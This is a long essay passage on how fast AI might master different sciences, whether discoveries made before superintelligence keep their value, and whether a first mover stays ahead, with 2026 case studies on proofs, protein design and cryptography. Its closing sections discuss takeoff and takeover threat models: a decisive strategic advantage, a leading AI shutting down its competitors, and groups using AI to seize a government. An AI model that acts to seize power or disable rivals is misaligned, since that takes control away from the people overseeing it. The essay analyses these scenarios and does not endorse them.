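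In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that Amodei's essay assumes five to ten years in which AI is much faster than the smartest people but only a bit smarter. The critic sees no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei does expect AI to build better AI, but thinks diminishing returns to intelligence will make this matter less than people imagine. If the critic is right, fields that lack ideas would move even faster than Amodei predicts, while fields that must wait for cells to grow would gain much less.

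### Trials, hospitals and regulators

Clinical trials combine several of these limits, so faster laboratory research doesn't speed up the development of a drug by the same factor. Suppose a new drug takes six years of laboratory research and eight years of trials. If AI does the laboratory research a hundred times as fast, the total falls from fourteen years to about eight years and three weeks, which is less than twice as fast for any one drug.

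But many drugs can go through those eight years of testing at once. If AI designed a thousand promising drugs in its first month and companies tested them all in parallel, the results would arrive together about eight years later. Medicine could then seem almost unaffected by superintelligence for most of a decade and gain several decades' worth of progress in the following year. The number of drugs tested would depend on how many patients volunteered and how many hospitals could take part. If researchers had to learn from one round of trials before designing the next, they would get only one round in those eight years.

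AI could also choose better drugs to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and AI raises this to one in two. Trials with the same hospitals and patients would then yield five times as many successful drugs, but none would arrive sooner. More powerful drugs could shorten some trials, because researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless doctors have an early sign they trust. Simulated patients could one day provide such signs, but researchers would first have to compare them with real patients.

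Some of the delay comes from institutions rather than nature. Amodei thinks bureaucracy slows trials unnecessarily, and suggests AI could help improve the system or set up jurisdictions with simpler rules. A government that allowed faster trials could get years ahead of one that didn't, even if both had the same AI, but it would also expose more people to drugs that turned out to be harmful.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), centres on institutions. They expect AI to change the world greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because a new method has to be turned into a useful product and then adopted by people and organisations. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan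 and Kapoor think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Electricity couldn't design better power stations, whereas AI can help design both better AI and the products that use it. That would speed up invention and product development more than adoption, which would still depend on decisions by hospitals and regulators.

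An AI can master part of a science before its discoveries are widely used. If an AI designs a better heart drug in 2031 and most doctors don't prescribe it until 2045, the AI has still mastered that piece of pharmacology. But slow adoption would help a country whose hospitals already use better medicines. Its patients would stay healthier than its rival's for years after the rival had overtaken it in the laboratory.

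Narayanan and Kapoor have also asked whether AI could slow science down, because producing more research isn't the same as making progress. If people had to check each paper by hand, a large number of plausible papers could make the good ones harder to find. This worry is weakest in mathematics, where a computer can do the checking.

### Mathematics and computing

Multiplying two square grids of numbers, or matrices, is one of the most common operations in computing. For grids with n rows and n columns, the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians wanted to know the lowest exponent that any method can reach, and many expected it to be 2. Volker Strassen got the exponent down to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371.

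*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced an upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication and a matching lower bound in about two months. The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. OpenAI's collection of machine-generated mathematics contained an upper bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one of exactly 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. A paper of 24 November gave a proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI also wrote the result in a form that a computer can check. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the school method, and according to the November paper, every method of a standard kind needs at least 500 million.

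The lower bound, the second half of this result, is harder to get by trial and error than the faster method, because it must hold for every possible method rather than a single example. The proof assumes that a better method exists and uses it to compress certain networks repeatedly, until they are smaller than another theorem allows. Mathematicians would call this argument an idea, so AI in 2026 was doing more than searching quickly.

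Other researchers could build on the faster method almost at once. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and another group extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had explained the proof for other specialists and written out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. None of this work needed a laboratory. Maier explains that the faster method won't make computers noticeably faster, because the theorem describes how the number of steps grows for very large grids, not how long real programs take.

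The invariant subspace problem shows how quickly a result can be checked. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem is whether, similarly, every well-behaved operation (a bounded linear operator) on certain infinite-dimensional spaces keeps some smaller closed part of the space within itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample that Claude had found. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov (2026) in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research").

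In the 1980s, mathematicians built counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, which have distances but not necessarily angles. Two preprints from 2023 argued that no counterexample exists for Hilbert spaces, which have both. Anthropic released its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, the website Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the proof and run it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Both preprints must therefore be wrong.

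Proofs without computer checks are less dependable. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October because of a sign error, and that none had a computer-checked version. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but people who couldn't follow its reasoning would need an independent check even more.

A checked proof can also leave people with very little understanding. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, and he released Lean code for checking it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Someone who read fifty pages a day would need almost fourteen years to finish it. AI could master mathematics, in the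 sense of establishing which statements are true, long before any person understood why they are true.

### Elliptic curves and proteins

Some questions in mathematics have stayed out of reach even with instant checking. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number of special ones. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1. The highest known rank was at least 28 in 2006 and at least 29 in 2024.

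Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, then broke the record in August 2026 by finding elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and 31. This took days, whereas mathematicians had spent years, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. Epoch AI had set rank 30 as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to reach it.

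That hope doesn't seem to have come true. In a November 2026 instalment of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes uses the race as an example of AI's current limits. All the new curves come from a technique that mathematician Noam Elkies invented in 2006. Searchers have gone through roughly 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32. Nobody knows whether ranks can keep rising for ever, and two of the record-holders told Quanta that they see no sign of any person or computer having the idea that would settle the question.

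The race to find elliptic curves of higher rank is weaker evidence against AI's ability to find new ideas than it seems. People don't have the idea needed to prove that ranks are unlimited either, and the matrix multiplication proof shows that AI can find new arguments in other areas. But the race does show that speed alone has limits even in mathematics, because more searching can find a curve of rank 33 without proving that ranks are unlimited, which no finite list of curves can do.

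Searching takes much more work in biology. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five target proteins in the human body. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company's November 2026 announcement, reports evidence of binding for all five. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound. The elliptic curve searchers could test about 30 million billion candidates for every design Onava tested.

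Results for individual targets varied widely around the average. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports 18 hits for the easiest target and only one for the hardest. If each target had an equal share of the designs, a laboratory would have to test about eight designs for a 90 per cent chance of a hit on the easiest target, and about 150 for the hardest. A laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once, so a low success rate at this stage raises costs but adds little time.

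GPT-6.2 proposed only the shapes, while a specialised model chose the amino acids and two others picked which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the result with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two studies used partly different targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from a known structure, and 85 per cent of its new sequences for one such protein bound their target.

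A better model could raise the 11 per cent figure within months, but the steps after binding are harder. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind, whether they are toxic or whether they do anything useful once attached. Finding out takes experiments in cells, then animals, then people, and each stage is slower than the last. An AI that got every binding test right first time would save weeks in a process that takes years.

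### Which sciences would come first?

The results of 2026 and the arguments about experiments suggest a rough order in which AI would master the sciences, depending mainly on how long it takes in each field to find out whether an idea works.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Likely timing of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, algorithms | Computer check, in minutes to days | Early |
| Protein design, chemistry, battery materials | Laboratory tests, in days to months, many at once | Soon after, if there are enough laboratories |
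| Aircraft, power stations, chip factories | Building and operating them, over months to years | Later, sooner with an industrial explosion |
| Medicine | Trials in people, often over years | Late, possibly with many advances at once |
| Particle physics | Instruments that take years to build | Late |

Parts of the same field could also advance at different speeds. Computational biology could move quickly while studies of ageing still took years, because they have to follow people as they age. An AI might design a better aircraft in a day, but building and certifying it could take five years. A century's worth of progress in a decade therefore seems likely for mathematics and plausible for laboratory chemistry. In medicine and heavy engineering, designs would probably arrive much faster than finished products for the first few years. How much faster depends mainly on how good simulations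 become and how soon robots can build laboratories, which we can't predict from the 2026 results.

A country with a thirty-year lead in medicines, batteries and aircraft would not lose it all at once. A rival with superintelligence might overtake it in batteries within a year or two by testing thousands of materials in parallel. To catch up in aircraft, the rival would still have to build factories. The lead in medicines that doctors trust could last at least as long as the clinical trials, unless the rival was willing to skip them.

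An AI that had mastered every science would still face limits. No intelligence can beat a mathematical lower bound of the kind in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, and known physics rules out travelling faster than light or erasing a bit of information without using energy. Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems would improve only slowly. A superintelligence also could not recover facts about past events that left no trace, or make people volunteer for a trial.

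Which sciences an AI could master also depends on the resources available where it is used. In a country with many laboratories but few factories, it might transform chemistry and leave aircraft almost unchanged. A country with neither could have the world's best designs but be unable to test them.

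## Would discoveries made before superintelligence still matter?

If superintelligence let a society advance ten times as fast as before, it would make up a 20-year deficit in science in about 2.2 years (20/9), as long as the leader carried on at the old pace. In general, a lead of L years lasts L/(m − 1) years against a rival that advances m times as fast.

Extra effort beforehand would help the leader very little. If its lead had been 50 years instead of 20, the rival would need about 5.6 years to catch up, only three years and four months longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same effect in a single field. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until that AI arrives, after which its discoveries far outnumber the earlier ones.

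This is the argument that earlier discoveries would stop mattering, in the sense that their owners would lose their advantage over rivals. The calculation leaves out any good the discoveries do in the meantime. It also treats scientific progress as if it followed a single path.

### Is scientific progress a single line?

Societies don't all make discoveries in the same order, so the one that is furthest along doesn't necessarily have everything that the others have. Potters in China were making porcelain about a thousand years before anyone in Europe worked out how, in 1708. By then Europeans had telescopes, pendulum clocks and calculus, but they still had to import porcelain. A society with superintelligence might similarly be far ahead overall but lack something that a slower society has, because it never looked for it.

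But a lead can also be less safe than the calculation implies. Many countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones. A superintelligence designing better batteries wouldn't have to repeat 20 years of failed designs either, because it could start from the leader's published work. The calculated 2.2 years may be too long for published science.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence* (2014), is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. If this is right, an inventor can make a major capability arrive sooner, but people would eventually have obtained it anyway.

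The conjecture covers capabilities rather than particular inventions. Preventing malaria is a capability that a dozen different vaccines might provide. The conjecture also gives no dates and doesn't cover observations of things that disappear. A linguist who records the last speaker of a language, or a biologist who samples a forest before loggers clear it, collects information that nobody can recover later. Superintelligence would make such records more valuable, because it could learn more from them than we can.

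### Would somebody else have found it?

The best historical evidence for the conjecture is that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries look unique only because everyone else working on them stopped when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or groups had made 179 of them, three had made 51, and four or more had made the other 34.

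These lists can't include discoveries that nobody made, so they don't show that every discovery is inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three in 61, which is close to Merton's counts. But nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples. So even if many discoveries are made more than once, more than a third of the possible discoveries could still be missed.

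With 10,000 people and the same 1,000 apples, the chance that everyone misses a given apple falls from 37 per cent to about one in 22,000. In this model, if AI increased research effort even tenfold, almost nothing within reach would stay undiscovered. The model's weakness is that it treats all apples as equally easy to reach. Some ideas are much harder than others, and researchers crowd around fashionable questions.

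Even if nobody else would have made a discovery until much later, it matters before superintelligence only if somebody uses it before then. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. Being first was worth little in the meantime, because hardly anyone had used his result.

### The wait calculation

Space travel raises a version of this problem. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves for another star today may arrive after people who left a century later. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this the incessant obsolescence postulate, which holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one with better equipment will get there sooner. This reasoning implies that nobody should ever leave.

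Andrew Kennedy showed in 2006 that the reasoning eventually fails. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) sets out Kennedy's "wait calculation", which adds the time before launch to the time spent travelling. If speed grows exponentially at a rate g, and the journey would take τ₀ years with today's ship, then a crew that leaves in year t arrives after

T(t) = t + τ₀ × e^(−gt)

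years. Waiting another year pays as long as it cuts more than a year from the journey. The total is smallest when the journey has shrunk to 1/g years.

Suppose the journey takes 1,000 years with today's ship, and speed doubles every 50 years. Then g, the growth rate of speed, is about 1.4 per cent a year, so waiting one year at first cuts almost 14 years from the journey. Once the journey takes only 72 years, waiting another year cuts it by just one year, so the crew should leave.

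| Launch | Length of journey | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 years | Year 1,000 |
| Year 100 | 250 years | Year 350 |
| Year 190 | 72 years | Year 262 |
| Year 250 | 31 years | Year 281 |
| Year 300 | 16 years | Year 316 |

Nobody can overtake the crew that leaves in year 190. The speed of light also limits overtaking. Breakthrough Starshot hopes to send probes at 20 per cent of the speed of light within a few decades, and after that their speed could rise at most fivefold. Such a probe would take 21 years to reach a star 4.2 light years away, and the fastest possible probe would take just over four. A later probe could get there first only if it left within 17 years of the earlier one.

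Similarly, a research project that will take decades is worth delaying if much faster methods are coming soon, while one that is nearly finished is usually worth completing. Unlike an overtaken ship, which has achieved very little, half-finished research can leave behind data, instruments and trained people that help whoever finishes the job. Superintelligence would also probably speed up research fairly suddenly rather than steadily, so the main uncertainty is when it will arrive.

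### Five years of work or six months

Suppose a team needs five years to make a discovery and an AI needs six months. If the AI starts three years after the team, it finishes 1.5 years before the team. If it starts six years after, the team makes the discovery 1.5 years sooner than the AI would have. The two tie if the AI starts 4.5 years after the team.

The AI could plausibly take six months to solve a problem that requires only thinking and computing. A new medicine might take it four years, most of them spent on trials.

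| AI starts in | Team's lead if the AI needs six months | Team's lead if the AI needs four years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | None; AI is 3.5 years earlier | Tie |
| Year 3 | None; AI is 1.5 years earlier | 2 years |
| Year 6 | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| Year 10 | 5.5 years | 9 years |

So the same forecast of superintelligence can be a good reason to abandon a theorem and a poor reason to abandon a drug trial.

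Nobody knows s, and planning on its average value underestimates the team's expected lead. Suppose the AI is equally likely to start in year 3, year 6 or year 12, and needs six months. A team that finishes in year 5 then has a lead of zero, 1.5 or 7.5 years, which averages three years. If the team planned only on the average starting date, year 7, it would expect a lead of 2.5 years. That estimate is too low because the lead can be very long if AI is late but can't fall below zero if AI is early. Most of the expected benefit comes from the case in which superintelligence takes longest, so a team should pay particular attention to it even if it thinks an early date is more likely.

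The value of a discovery made before superintelligence is its benefit up to the time the AI would have made it, plus whatever lasts after that. If a drug arrives 1.5 years early, the people it saves in that time are still alive after the AI would have found it. The lasting benefits also include their children and the work they go on to do.

Choices that are hard to reverse also last. Early English railway builders put their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and more than half of the world's railway lines still use that width. A superintelligence might quickly calculate a better width, but using it would still require relaying the track. A discovery made shortly before superintelligence could similarly determine which technical standard hospitals adopt or what a treaty bans.

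The largest lasting effect would probably come from influencing the AI itself, for instance by giving developers a method of controlling it just in time to use. A team that loses the race can still influence the AI's work. If s is 3, the team has three years of results to hand over, and these might save the AI from running an experiment that takes years.

### Differential technological development

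Even if people will eventually invent everything important, they can still influence the order in which they invent it. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers.

Suppose engineered viruses become easy to make in year 8 and a good general defence arrives in year 10. If each year without the defence carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody releases a virus, the total risk over the two years is about 4 per cent. Researchers who bring the defence forward by two years remove this risk, even though both technologies would have arrived anyway. In his book, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. He would prefer superintelligence to come first, because it could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology,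 while nanotechnology would do much less to make superintelligence safe.

A takeoff changes the length of these gaps. If every technology arrived ten times as fast, the two-year gap would shrink to about ten weeks. But technologies would not all speed up equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests protecting against engineered diseases by stockpiling protective equipment and installing lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. Factories have to make this equipment and people have to install the lamps, whereas a virus might need only a design and a small laboratory. In that case AI could make the gap longer. This is a good reason to build defences before superintelligence, not just design them.

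The principle is hard to apply. A study of how viruses spread can help someone design either a vaccine or a weapon. Slowing a dangerous technology also requires rivals to cooperate, whereas one laboratory can develop a defence by itself.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a tempting argument for working only on the control of superintelligence. The argument is that a superintelligence with harmful goals would take over, so other problems wouldn't matter, while one with good goals could solve those problems for us. They agree that some problems can wait. Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late in a technology explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for these now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

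But they think some problems arise too early to be left to superintelligence. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government. A later superintelligence might be able to work out exactly how to restore the balance of power, but the same group would control that superintelligence.

Other problems have to be dealt with early, even though they arise late. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. Major agreements on the use of outer space are likely by around 2027, and the last significant one remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the United States and China might agree to share power before either knows who will win, because each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything to a 20 per cent chance of getting it all. A side that already had superintelligence would have much less reason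 to agree.

Superintelligence also might not shorten every delay. Treaties can take years to negotiate, people need time to learn a subject, and politicians serve for fixed terms. Work that depends on these has to start well before anyone needs the results.

Finally, early work can affect how soon and how well superintelligence helps people. Researchers can collect data so that AI becomes useful in a field sooner, and governments can change the rules that stop officials from using it. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser will challenge a politician's mistakes or flatter them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gaining even a few months could be enormously valuable when change is so fast.

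They apply similar reasoning to AI research. Faster progress in algorithms today would leave less room for improvement later, so the feedback loop might run for less time before chips ran short. The takeoff would start sooner but be less abrupt. This could give people more time to react during the takeoff but less time to prepare beforehand. The net effect is very uncertain, but an algorithm could matter in this way even after every competitor had found it.

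Bostrom's test is probably still the most useful one for an individual researcher: will anyone need the answer before AI could supply it? A method for detecting hidden goals in AI passes this test, and so does a survey of coral reefs that may be gone in ten years. A drug for a common disease may or may not pass, depending on how soon such AI arrives and how long the trials take.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

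Three discoveries from 2026 show what can happen to a research lead when AI companies can put thousands of AI agents on one problem. The best known concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions in three dimensions can develop a singularity in finite time, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

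Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The company used roughly 10,000 agents, which found the proof in 88 hours and cost "millions of dollars".

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and hurried to use it first, and whether their private work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

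OpenAI denies looking at either mathematician's user data while it worked on the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear to be different. But Mills also quotes the company admitting that it "cannot rule out" an indirect connection, in which anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI considers this unlikely. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the company says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

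The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the head start was easy to lose on either account. If Buckmaster's suspicion is correct, the work leaked through a competitor's tool. If OpenAI's account is correct, nobody had to leak any mathematics, because a rumour that AI had solved problems of this kind was enough to make the attempt seem worth millions of dollars. Keeping a proof secret therefore protects a lead only while rivals don't suspect that the proof exists.

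The other work still mattered after OpenAI's proof, which allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force, a stronger result that the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). If they would have finished that day even without OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI brought the solution of the prize problem forward by 73 days. Getting a proof with no immediate practical use 73 days earlier matters little, so most of what was at stake was credit.

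Credit matters to mathematicians partly because jobs and funding depend on it. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September. They criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on understanding. In this case, computer checking largely resolves the concern about correctness, but not the one about credit. Mathematicians who understand why a proof works may also still be valuable after AI has found it.

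### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these down to 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on the best 20 for people to read.

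One of these systems combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters. The layout resembles CRISPR, which researchers also first noticed as a strange pattern in bacterial DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed this system, because such software looks only for features specified in advance. Human experts can spot other oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

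Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre came across them in 2022, and that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

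Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre later told CNN that the two teams had "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic's technical report gives this some support, since its human authors directed the analysis after the search, though the search ran without human intervention.

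Other scientists disagree about how much the agents achieved. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field already knew about these systems. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes the objection that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does.

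Nobody has done that yet. Anthropic's laboratory showed that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA, so the repeats presumably have some function. The laboratory has not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it can edit genes.

If the two findings are the same, 21 hours of searching wiped out a lead of at least a year in noticing the pattern, a task that needs only data and computers. The Copenhagen team presumably spent its four years on more than noticing repeats, so the comparison doesn't show that AI does this kind of biology a thousand times as fast. The laboratory work is still open to everyone, and the Copenhagen team could be ahead if it has unpublished experiments on what the enzymes do.

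The team in the dispute had published nothing, so it couldn't prove its priority, and other biologists couldn't build on its work. Publishing early would have protected the team's credit but let competitors see where to look. Researchers could instead keep unpublished work away from AI companies, and Mestre has said he will stop using Claude. If many researchers did the same, they would protect their ideas but lose a tool that makes them faster, while the companies kept searching for discoveries.

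### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

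This looks like the kind of multiple discovery that Merton collected, though the statement doesn't make clear whether both companies found the same weaknesses. The companies are also less independent than two strangers, because they train similar models on much the same published mathematics. But that similarity makes it more likely that another company with a comparable model will find the weaknesses too. The statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

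Finding such a weakness first is valuable mostly because it gives warning time. The companies told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. If an attacker finds the same weakness a year from now, anyone who has switched by then is safe. If the attacker needs only three months, a company that switches at the end of June is exposed for almost four months.

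A short head start can therefore matter a great deal here, even though somebody else would probably have found the weaknesses soon. The benefit could also last if the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, which the companies have not said. An attacker could then record messages today and read them years later, so switching a month earlier would protect that month's messages for good.

People disagree about how much to keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that publishing the methods would help attackers. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The US National Security Agency (NSA) apparently wanted more caution. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises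 a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to pause this work.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of flaws in the internet's cryptography is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Outsiders also have trouble judging the danger. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent.

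Secrecy also makes defense harder, because a bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to fix first. But naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to search, and OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes suggests that a much vaguer hint can be enough. The companies have already revealed that there is something to find. That makes it more important to switch quickly, because the warning that helps defenders also gives others a reason to start searching.

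## Would whoever gets superintelligence first stay ahead?

If technology advances at ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times it equals fifty. A rival that reaches the same speed is still only six months behind in calendar time.

The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whoever has it might choose not to use it, or might try and fail. Staying ahead in science requires much less. A country could lead in every field for a century without being able to conquer anyone, and its rivals would still have lost the advantage their older discoveries once gave them.

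In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses two identical cars to explain the difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability. The cars join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If both gain 3 metres per second every second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off, and 90 metres ahead once both reach 108 kilometres an hour.

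A project that starts earlier than its rivals can pull further ahead in capability without being better than they are, as long as it keeps its lead in time. Keeping that lead is the hard part, because rivals can learn from whatever the leader does.

### One project or many?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008. Both thought machines could eventually surpass people, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

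Yudkowsky later asked why the most advanced country isn't moving further and further ahead, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge spreads between countries. China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But our ancestors did get far ahead of the other apes, because a gene for a better brain couldn't spread to chimpanzees.

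Yudkowsky expects AI projects to be more like species than countries. In the most extreme version, there are only a few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their systems are so different that an improvement to one is useless to another. A seven-day lead could then grow large enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. But technology would have to advance more than 1,500 times as fast as normal for seven days to equal thirty years of ordinary progress.

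Yudkowsky's main reason is the size of the gains from self-improvement. Suppose a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds. Nobody else would be likely to find the trick in that time, so the discoverer would win regardless of other conditions. Yudkowsky doesn't find this case plausible, but it shows why very large gains would favour a single winner. The argument from incompatible systems has held up less well, because the leading companies now build similar models and competitors can train a model on the answers of a better one.

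Hanson objects that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so improving it takes thousands of innovations. A small project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, without the money it could earn by selling its improvements. He compares people who expect this to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" will involve iron and coal and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

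In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson lists three requirements for a local explosion, each of which would be unusual. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works for a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

General-purpose models have weakened part of this case. A single company's models now prove theorems, write software and design proteins, so one project can evidently improve at many things at once. But several companies have done this at about the same time, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project leaving everyone else behind.

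Even if Hanson is right, people without AI could fall far behind. Yudkowsky points out that AI systems might trade improvements freely with each other, while humans couldn't install them in their brains. A country without a superintelligence would still be behind in a world where a hundred of them compete and no single one wins.

### Does gradual progress keep rivals close?

Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected AI to start with scanned human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) doesn't depend on scanned brains. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so we should expect someone to build a slightly worse version of any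 world-changing AI first. That version would already change the world a great deal.

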